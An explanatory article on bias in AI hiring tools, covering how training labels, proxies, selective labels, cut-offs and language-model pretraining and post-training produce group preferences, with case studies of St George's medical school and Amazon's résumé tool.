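# Bias in AI hiring systems: how training data shapes model preferences, and the dispute over the word

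## How AI hiring systems score applicants

AI hiring systems score, rank or reject job applicants. Many employers buy them from specialist vendors to cut a large pool of applications down to a number that recruiters can read. Some learn which applicants to favor from the employer's own records, while others draw on large collections of text unrelated to the employer. Researchers, regulators and vendors disagree about whether these systems are biased, a word with several senses in this field. Applying any of those senses to a tool requires knowing where in the hiring process it is used and what its score represents.

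### From advertisement to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States and divides hiring into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer.

A hiring manager first decides what the job involves, and recruiters then advertise it or approach likely candidates. Some recruiters use a language model to write the job description, the interview questions and the rubric for grading the answers. Job sites use algorithms to choose who sees an advertisement. Recruiters also search databases of profiles for people who have not applied. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, points out that even a perfect ranking cannot help a qualified candidate whom the search missed.

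Software screens most job applicants. The average corporate job posting drew 250 applicants, according to Axios' *Tech's double-edged sword in the job market* (2021), and large employers can receive thousands. An applicant tracking system, the database where an employer keeps its applications, splits each résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and degrees. Filters then remove anyone who fails a fixed requirement, such as a work permit or a location. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, said in Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? ‘Hidden’ workforce* (2021) that half of US companies filter out applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history. A recruiter sets these rules, which the software applies as pass or fail without any learning. If the software misreads a résumé or treats missing information as a "no", the result can be wrong.

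A model may then score or rank the applicants who remain. Some employers add an assessment at this point, such as a test, a recorded video interview or computer games, and a program scores the results.

At the interview stage, software can write questions, conduct the interview, transcribe and summarize it, and score the answers. Zhao and Wei describe a field experiment in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. People usually make the job offer as well. Surati and colleagues examined the products recruiters commonly use and found AI functions in every stage of hiring except the offer.

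A low score at screening can settle an application even though people control the offer and no program has formal authority to reject anyone. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her filter had removed. Both felt in charge of their decisions.

### Features, labels, scores and thresholds

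A *feature* is a piece of information about an applicant that a program takes as input, such as years of experience, the phrase "increased revenue" on a résumé, or a reaction time in a game. A *label* is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, such as "was hired" or a manager's rating. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a typical case in which developers take features from current employees' résumés and use those employees' sales numbers as the label. Training then identifies which words on a résumé tend to go with high sales, so developers don't have to write the rules by hand.

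The output for a new applicant is a *score*. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this type, the score comes from a weighted sum of the features:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight training gave it, and b is a constant. An applicant whose z is 0 gets a score of 0.5. If the phrase "increased revenue" has a weight of 0.8, adding it to that applicant's résumé raises the score to about 0.69, whether or not the claim is true.

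Some tools recommend every applicant who scores above a fixed *threshold*, so the result depends only on the applicant's own score. Many others rank applicants and forward only the top 20 or the top 100, so a person with the same score can be left out if enough others score higher.

A score's meaning depends on the label, the outcome the model was trained to predict. If the label was whether past applicants were hired, a score of 0.7 estimates the chance that the employer's past recruiters would have hired this person. If the label was a manager's rating, the same score estimates the chance of a good rating. Neither score measures ability directly, and a recruiter who sees only "0.7" cannot tell which outcome it refers to.

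### A classifier trained on an employer's records

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here "recommend" and "do not recommend". The best-documented example in hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games until another company acquired it in 2022. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

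Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, altruism and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier on features drawn from how people played. The positive examples were at least 50 people who currently held the job, and the negative examples were random profiles from the company's database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold at 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below the threshold. Because each position drew about 2,400 applications, Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. Some clients saw a finer scale, with a "highly recommend" category or five tiers, which gave recruiters more control over the cut-off.

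In this design, the employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees would serve as positive examples. The negative examples were drawn at random from everyone who had played the games, rather than from poor workers or people the employer had turned down. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played more like the chosen employees than like players in general. It did not measure whether people who play that way do the job better.

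### An embedding model that ranks résumés by similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a passage of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. To rank applicants, the program computes one vector for the job description and one for each résumé. It then measures how closely each pair points in the same direction, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

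similarity = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)

Here r is the résumé's vector and j is the job description's. A value near 1 means the model represents the two texts as close in meaning. The program sorts the résumés by this value and passes on those at the top. It can compute the résumé vectors in advance, so the method works on very large pools. One benchmark that Zhao and Wei describe matches nearly 300 job descriptions against nearly 200,000 résumés.

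Semantic search can match an applicant who "ran payroll for forty staff" to an advertisement for "compensation administration", which keyword search may miss. Keyword search is still better at finding exact credentials and rare technologies, so many systems use both.

Developers can train an embedding model for hiring on matched pairs of résumés and jobs. Training moves the vectors of matched pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Zhao and Wei describe a family of such models, called ConFit, in which one version also generates a hypothetical ideal résumé for each job to aid the comparison. The results depend heavily on which pairs the developers count as matches. An employer can also use a general-purpose embedding model, which requires no hiring records or other labels about work. Its score measures how closely a résumé resembles the job advertisement, so an applicant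 who rewrites a résumé to echo the advertisement can expect to move up.

### A language model asked to judge

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. To use one for screening, a recruiter or vendor writes a prompt containing the job description, the résumé and perhaps a rubric, and asks for a score, a verdict or a ranking. The request can be informal. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description, and called the answer "a helpful tip".

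The prompt can present one applicant at a time, two side by side, or a whole list. Scoring applicants one at a time takes little compute, but the scores are poorly calibrated across applicants, so someone who scores 81 may not be a stronger applicant than someone who scores 78. Comparing two applicants gives a clearer preference. Presenting a list comes closest to what the recruiter wants, but the order of the résumés can affect the result, and a long list may not fit in the prompt.

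An employer can use a language model without supplying training examples, so there may be no labels from its own records to inspect. The model processes the whole document rather than a fixed set of features, including the applicant's name and hobbies unless someone removes them. Language models also produce reasons for their scores, which recruiters may find reassuring. Zhao and Wei advise checking these reasons against the résumé, since a plausible explanation can have no basis in the applicant's record.

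The designs often work in sequence. A keyword search and an embedding model might retrieve a few hundred résumés, a filter might remove those without a work permit, and a language model might reorder the top 20 for a recruiter. Any claim about whether "the tool" favors some applicants needs to specify the step, because a fair final ranking doesn't help people whom an earlier step removed.

### How many employers use them

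Estimates of AI use in human resources (HR) vary widely with the question and the sample. The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional body, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These figures are rough, because SHRM did not weight the answers to match the national mix of employers, and the report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. An earlier SHRM survey, cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), put the use of AI for HR tasks at 43% in 2025, up from 26% in 2024. The lower figure in December more likely reflects a different question or sample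 than a decline in AI use.

Individual use looks similar, with 36.3% of people using AI for HR purposes at least weekly in a survey of 1,725 that accompanied the hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026). Vendors tend to report higher figures. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), based on over 3,100 hiring managers, puts use at 43% for résumé screening alone.

The US Census Bureau has the most representative sample, though it asks a broader question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on its data, found that 18% of US firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share that formally uses AI in hiring cannot be higher, although recruiters sometimes use chatbots their firm has not adopted. Weighted by number of employees, the figure rises to 32%. Larger firms use AI more, so the share of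 firms understates a typical applicant's chance of encountering it.

All of this seems inconsistent with the common claim that over 90% of US employers screen applicants with algorithms, which Bommasani and colleagues repeat in their opening sentence. The figure comes from a survey published in 2021 by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. According to HR Executive's *HR tech Number of the Day*, 94% of the employers surveyed used recruiting software for an initial filtering or ranking of middle-skill candidates, and 92% did so for high-skill candidates.

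The 90% figure comes from a survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, it applies only to those who already had a recruitment management system. It counts those who used the system to filter or rank applicants by any method, with or without AI. Axios described "automated systems", and the filters that Fuller, a co-author of the study, described to the Harvard Gazette look for keywords, degrees and gaps in employment. Fuller wished that employers would adopt something more intelligent than these pass-or-fail rules. The figure therefore does not show how many US employers use AI.

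### One tool, 1,000 applicants

An invented example makes it possible to compare the different senses of bias on the same numbers. A tool screens 1,000 applicants for one type of job. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 300 would earn a "strong" rating from their manager if the employer hired them. Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 120 would. The tool recommends some people of each kind:

| Applicants | Number | Recommended | Not recommended |
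|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would be rated strong | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Group A, others | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Group B, would be rated strong | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Group B, others | 280 | 56 | 224 |

No real employer has a table like this, because nobody rates the work of applicants who weren't hired. The example also doesn't establish whether the managers' ratings are accurate, or why a larger share of one group would be rated strong. Later sections use these counts to show that whether the tool is biased depends on which definition of bias is applied.

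## Preferences learned from past hiring decisions

A model has no preference among applicants before training. In the logistic regression described earlier, every weight can start at zero, so that everyone scores 0.5. The training program compares each past applicant's score with the label (1 if the employer hired the person, 0 if not) and adjusts the weights to bring scores and labels closer together. It repeats this until the weights satisfy one condition for every feature j:

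Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

Here yᵢ is the label of past applicant i, pᵢ is that applicant's score, and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j on the application. When a feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the condition makes the average score of past applicants with the feature equal to the share of them the employer hired. If recruiters hired 20% of past applicants from a certain college, those applicants score 0.20 on average. Many developers also penalize large weights, which makes the match approximate. The calculation is the same whether recruiters had good or bad reasons for hiring so few applicants from that college.

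Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a widely cited law review article, argued that this kind of training can discriminate without any prejudice on the developers' part. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explained the process to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. An employer must first turn "good employee" into something measurable, and each definition can affect groups differently. The past examples may reflect prejudice or include too few people from some groups. The recorded features may be too coarse to pick out the good applicants in a group, and the most useful features may also reveal who belongs to it. An employer could exploit these problems to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst thought that less pressing, since intentional discrimination is already hard to prove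 and a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a costly way of hiding it.

### Labels that record who was hired

When a model is trained to predict past hiring decisions, any prejudice in those decisions can pass into its scores. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. Training gives those colleges negative weights, so their new graduates score lower. The records contain no sign that the rejected applicants could have done the job.

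In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), the economists Rambachan and Roth model a decision-maker who estimates how each person will turn out and applies a harsher cut-off to one group. They prove that the harsher the cut-off, the less favorable that group's scores become when an algorithm learns to predict the decisions.

An employer can avoid copying its recruiters' decisions by training a model on a measure of job performance, such as managers' ratings, but then it relies on the managers' judgment. In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, a review of research on algorithmic bias, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that race, gender, attractiveness and accent can affect how assessors rate people. As Brookings points out, a model can look valid because it predicts such ratings accurately. Even an accurately recorded outcome can reflect unequal conditions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*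 (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a university whose hostile climate lowers women's grades. A model trained on those grades would predict lower grades for future female applicants.

### Outcomes known only for those hired

Another limitation of performance labels is that they exist only for people the employer hired. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of screening algorithms that try out unfamiliar kinds of applicants, had demographic data on everyone who applied to a firm, but hiring and offer outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed. When an algorithm picked someone the firm had not interviewed, there was no outcome to check.

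Selective labels can raise the scores of the very group that recruiters disfavored. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants with identical résumés. In each group, 50 people interview well, and 80% of them would do good work. The other 50 interview badly, and 40% of them would. So 60% of each group would do good work. Recruiters hire everyone in group A, but from group B they hire only those who interviewed well. The interview impressions never reach the dataset. A model that sees the résumé and the group then gives these scores:

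| Label | Records used | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was hired | All applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Does good work | Hired applicants only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Was hired and does good work | All applicants | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In the second row, group B scores higher because recruiters held its members to a higher standard, so the ones they hired were unusually good. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. The score of 0.80 is also wrong, since only 60% of group B would do good work, but this error favors group B. In the third row, the developer counts everyone recruiters turned down as a failure, and group B is again at a disadvantage. A model that learns to recognize current employees, as pymetrics' models did, is closest to the first row, because only people the employer hired can be current employees.

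Rambachan and Roth tested their mathematical result on New York City police records from 2008 to 2013, which show whether a person was carrying contraband only if the police searched them. They hid some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans, then trained models on the remaining data. As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the model that predicted searches placed more there. The simulation supports their result, but it cannot show how often the first effect, bias reversal, occurs in hiring.

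The result also depends on conditions that a real employer may not meet. Recruiters must have useful information that is missing from the dataset, and managers must rate both groups' work fairly, because underrating group B could cancel the advantage. The model must also be able to identify the group, directly or from other features. When those features only weakly indicate the group, more recruiter bias can move the gap between the groups' scores in either direction.

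### Groups with few examples

Training reduces the total error over all records, so a large group influences the weights more than a small one. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with a few older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials from the many younger employees who also do well. A model trained on this employer's records will probably learn to value the younger employees' credentials. Its overall accuracy may hide the problem. In an extreme case given by Brookings, a model that is wrong about everyone in a group making up 5% of the population and right about everyone else would still be 95% accurate.

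A typical model gives a weight of zero to a college that never appears in the hiring records, because it has no examples to learn from. Graduates of that college are then at a disadvantage against applicants from colleges with positive weights, even though the employer has never rejected any of them.

Having few records from one group does not by itself make a model prefer another. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and recruiters hire 10% of each. A word that appears only on women's résumés then has no connection with being hired, which gives training no basis for penalizing it. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* attributes the danger to differences between groups in how features relate to outcomes, because the model will mostly fit the larger group. The smaller group's records can also be unrepresentative by chance.

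Coarse features can make predictions worse for some groups even when there are plenty of examples. Barocas and Selbst cite the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. It doesn't distinguish capable people who did not attend a prestigious university from less capable people who also did not, and some groups have more of these capable people than others. More detailed information could distinguish them, but employers have to pay to collect it, and the university's name is free.

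### Proxies and the deleted column

A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about group membership without recording it directly. The vendor Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. Because of residential segregation, that distance can also be highly correlated with race. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv left distance out of its model but that other companies used it. They saw no obvious rule for how useful a feature must be, or how closely it may track a group, for an employer to be allowed to rely on it.

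Developers often try to prevent discrimination by deleting the gender or race column from the training data. An invented set of records shows why a preference can survive. The 500 men and 500 women in it are equally able, but recruiters hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Many of the women list a certain hobby, which has nothing to do with the work and did not affect the recruiters' decisions:

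| Past applicants | Number | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the hobby | 400 | 80 |
| Men with the hobby | 100 | 40 |
| Women without the hobby | 100 | 20 |
| Men without the hobby | 400 | 160 |

With the gender column included, the model predicts a 0.20 chance of being hired for women and 0.40 for men. The hobby gets a weight of zero because, within each gender, it makes no difference to the chance of being hired. Recruiters hired 120 of the 500 people with the hobby and 180 of the 500 without it, so once the developer deletes the gender column, the model predicts a 0.24 chance for people with the hobby and 0.36 for those without it. The hobby's weight falls to about −0.58.

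Women now score 0.264 on average and men 0.336. Deleting the column cut the gap from 20 points to about 7, but it also lowered the scores of men with the hobby. A second, unrelated hobby with the same split between men and women would widen the gap to almost 11 points if the model scores each combination of hobbies by its past hiring rate.

Real résumés contain many clues to an applicant's gender. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They paired men and women with similar skills, experience and degrees, then trained classifiers to guess gender from the text. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a classifier correctly ranks a randomly chosen man and woman. Random guessing gives 0.5. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.85 on the full text and 0.75 after the researchers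 removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. A neural network that also used context scored 0.82 on the stripped text. Words such as "forklift" and "sergeant" pointed to men, and "ballet" and "receptionist" to women.

Parasurama and Sedoc then removed the words that best predicted gender, thousands at a time. They could lower the neural network's AUROC to about 0.7 before a separate model that predicted callbacks began to lose accuracy. Getting it close to 0.5 required removing 40,000 features. These figures may overstate how much gender information the deletions removed, because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier on the shortened résumés, and a retrained one might have found other clues. The study showed that a screening model could infer gender but did not measure how much the callback model relied on that ability.

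In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone argues for modifying the training data instead of just withholding the protected category, because other information can stand in for it. Experimenters have tried a version of this approach on real hiring records, but two older cases have shaped the debate about learned preferences far more.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

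In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. It was meant to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the school's selectors made their choices and kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with their gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The best contemporary account is *A blot on the profession*, an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in the *British Medical Journal*.

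The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that as many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or race.

In late 1986, two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination and published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a government minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures, according to Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988). The school also offered places to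 three applicants it had turned down.

In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office where an administrator was entering applications, and asking to see one applicant's score with different personal details. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would lead to an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, which would not. Collier was told that race counted much more heavily than sex. Collier also cites an internal memo showing that the administrator had raised concerns in 1984 and that a manager had told him to keep them confidential. The basic account agrees with the editorial, but the two scores rest on one person's memory 34 years later.

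Later accounts often present the case as an early example of machine learning. The Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination* describes a program trained on a sample of past screenings, and a review in the legal journal Jotwell also refers to a trained algorithm. According to the editorial, Franglen analyzed the selectors' choices and adjusted the program himself. The school did copy past decisions, but the editorial doesn't indicate that a computer learned the rules from data. Eticas also gives the figure of 60 applicants without making clear that it was an annual estimate. The program used surname and birthplace as proxies for race but used sex directly, so the case is only partly an example of proxy discrimination.

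Accounts also disagree about whether the program made the bias worse. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* says the tool was meant to make admissions fairer and "did just the opposite". Lowry and Macpherson wrote that it only reflected bias already in the system, citing its close correlation with the selectors' gradings. That correlation cannot settle the question, because a program can agree with selectors on most applicants and still be harsher on one group among the rest. Even if it had matched 95% of their decisions, the other 5% would have been 100 applicants a year, more than the estimated number who lost an interview.

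About 12% of students at St George's nevertheless had names that the editorial classed as non-European, a higher share than at most London medical schools. At Westminster Medical School, the share was 5%. These figures do not measure how fairly the schools selected students, because nobody knew what share of applicants had such names.

### Amazon's résumé tool

A Reuters story by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, made the Amazon case public. It relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognize about 50,000 terms from past résumés, and the tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

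By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool lowered the ratings of résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's club, and of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favored verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the particular terms it had found as neutral, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

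Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random, according to Dastin's sources. The headline of Meyer's (2018) *Fortune* article, *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, went on to give discrimination against women as the reason, leaving out the evidence that the tool did not work.

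Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The case therefore documents a preference in an experimental tool, but not how many women, if any, lost a job because of it.

More basically, Dastin reports that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men, but does not give the label, the outcome they were trained to predict. Parasurama and Sedoc state that the model had learned from hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. If so, the shortage of women would not by itself explain the penalty, as the example of 900 men and 100 women shows. Amazon would also have had to hire women at a lower rate than men, at least among otherwise similar applicants.

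In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman describes a tool that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data. With that design, training data made up mostly of men's résumés could be enough to create a preference for men's typical wording, even if past recruiters had been fair. Goodman presumes that few Amazon engineers had attended the two women's colleges, but Dastin does not report this. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

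### Experiments that changed the training data

If a model's preference came entirely from group differences in past decisions, balancing those decisions in the training data should remove it. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on records of 2,501 people who applied for jobs in a US service industry. The label was whether the employer had passed each person to the next stage. It had passed 60% of White applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the White rate, was therefore 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants, where 1 would mean equal rates.

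The researchers changed these ratios in the training data, mostly by duplicating the records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed. They created versions with ratios from 0.6 to 1.4, and a ratio of 1.4 reversed the original differences. Some models used transcripts of five video interview answers, some used questionnaires about traits such as sociability and work ethic, and some used both. The researchers trained 9,702 models and tested them on applicants whose records they had left unchanged.

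More balanced training data led to more balanced recommendations, but the effect was small. Raising the training ratio from 0.6 to 1.4 increased the average Black–White ratio in recommendations from 0.69 to 0.84 for the questionnaire models and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the interview models. For the most accurate model, which used both sources, equalizing the pass rates in the training data raised the Black–White ratio only from 0.715 to 0.747 and the Hispanic–White ratio only from 0.611 to 0.649.

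This is probably because the added copies changed how many people in each group had passed, but not how the groups differed in their answers. Answers more common among successful applicants still raised scores, so a group that gave those answers less often still scored lower. Also equalizing the number of people from each group usually raised the ratios by only about 0.01. Artificial applicants, created by blending the records of similar real ones, worked about as well as copies.

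Balancing also reduced the best model's accuracy slightly, from 70.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, and Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, so the drop is not evidence that the employer would have hired worse workers. Their records also came from a single employer and were few by machine learning standards. The researchers expected more accurate models to respond even less to balancing.

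### Whether models widen existing gaps

Lowry and Macpherson defended the St George's program by saying that it added no new bias, and people often defend hiring models in general the same way. The claim holds for average scores in a simple case, the logistic regression described above. When the gender column is present, that model gives men and women average scores equal to their past hiring rates.

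Employers usually act on a cut-off, however, and a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in selection. In the example with the hobby, the model without the gender column gave women an average score of 0.264 and men 0.336, a smaller gap than the one in past hiring. If the employer sets the cut-off at 0.30, the tool recommends only people without the hobby, who make up 20% of the women and 80% of the men. It therefore recommends women at a quarter of the rate of men, whereas the recruiters had hired them at half the rate. With the gender column restored, the same cut-off would recommend every man and no women.

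The models that Hickman and colleagues trained on unaltered records also departed from the employer's own ratios, in both directions. The researchers set each model to pass half of all applicants, close to the 49.4% the employer had passed:

| Source of the decisions | Black–White ratio | Hispanic–White ratio | Agreement with the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 0.77 | 0.62 | – |
| Questionnaire models, average | 0.692 | 0.753 | 56.8% |
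| Interview models, average | 0.869 | 0.795 | 62.5% |
| Most accurate model | 0.715 | 0.611 | 70.6% |

The average interview model narrowed the gaps between Black and White applicants and between Hispanic and White applicants. The average questionnaire model narrowed the Hispanic–White gap but widened the Black–White gap. An employer would probably choose the most accurate model, which widened the Black–White gap and left the Hispanic–White gap almost unchanged, so the averages are a poor guide to what an employer would deploy. Among the models that used only interviews, the most accurate had a Black–White ratio of 0.712, far below the average of 0.869.

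A model can widen a gap when its features separate the groups more sharply than the recruiters' decisions did, or when the cut-off falls between the groups' typical scores. It can narrow a gap when its features carry little information about the group, and it can reverse one when the label is based on employees' job performance and one group had to meet a higher standard to be hired. Hickman and colleagues note that impact ratios are more likely to fall below 0.8, a common warning level in the United States, when an employer accepts a smaller share of applicants. A model tested by passing half of its applicants may therefore show a wider gap when an employer uses it to pick the top 10%.

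## Preferences language models learn from text and post-training

A general-purpose language model asked to compare two résumés may prefer women to men or one race to another, even though the employer has given it no hiring records to learn from. These preferences come partly from the text it learned to predict and partly from post-training, in which developers train it to follow instructions and respect certain norms.

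Training a model to predict text resembles the training described earlier, with the next word as the label. If "she" rather than "he" follows a mention of a nurse in 80 of every 100 similar passages, the model minimizes its error by giving "she" a probability of about 0.8. That calculation doesn't distinguish a fact about who works as a nurse from a stereotype, or from writers' habits in choosing which nurses to mention.

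### Names and occupations in word embeddings

Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, which assign each word one vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, tested vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text. Their measure compares a word w with two lists of words, A and B:

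s(w) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured whether names in a word embedding lie closer to pleasant words such as "love" or to unpleasant words such as "abuse". They took the names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés and found that applicants with typically White names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with typically Black names. In the embedding, the White names were also closer to the pleasant words, by 1.5 standard deviations on a scale that cannot exceed 2. This test involved no hiring decisions, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview.

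The same method also recovered facts about employment. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of its US workforce. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that no algorithm could by itself separate prejudice from such facts, because prejudice differs from them only in its harmful consequences. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found, however, that the gender associations in embeddings matched people's ratings of how stereotyped an occupation was more closely than they matched the actual share of women in it.

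Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, described how gender associations in a word embedding could affect a search ranking. In their hypothetical example, a search for a computer science student finds two web pages that are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. John's page would rank higher because computing terms were closer to male names in their embedding. A program that ranks résumés by similarity to a job description could make the same error. Deleting names might not prevent it, since words with no explicit gender also carried gender associations. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed about two-thirds of its link with "softball" to gender.

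The famous analogy in their title is weak evidence. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) showed that the standard code for solving analogies could not return any word from the question. Given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", it had to return something other than "computer programmer". Without that restriction, it returned "computer programmer". Nissim and colleagues still agreed that embeddings contain human biases, and objected only to using analogies to measure them.

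### What base models retain

Large language models process words in context, but they pick up many of the same associations as models that give each word one fixed vector. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) checked this directly in OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and found that only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. They then had the base model continue neutral phrases such as "On a typical day, the plumber". Its output closely followed the proportions in the training text but mentioned women slightly less often.

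These associations form early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They measured which of two sentences a model rated more probable, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply during the first 7% of training on text and changed little afterwards, even during post-training. The preference was stronger for word pairings that were more common in the training text.

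Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene while the base model is learning from text, but their comparison of 25 training mixtures suggests this would be difficult. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to neutral but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests they used.

The finding that post-training changes little doesn't settle where a model's hiring preferences come from, because rating the probability of a sentence is a different task from choosing an applicant. A model can retain a stereotyped association and still answer differently when someone asks it for a decision.

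### How post-training changes the output

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then often show it pairs of answers, one marked as better, and train it to favor answers like the better one. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check or score well with a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The examples, comparisons and rewards are all training data that the developer selects.

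Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through post-training. They prompted each version to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without telling it the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on answer pairs, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model made half the workers in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share to 76%.

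The occupational stereotypes remained after this shift, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Thaler and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the older OLMo, whose post-trained versions mentioned women much more often, but still least often for manual jobs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, usually raised models' expertise scores overall but left the differences between demographic groups, and their order, mostly unchanged.

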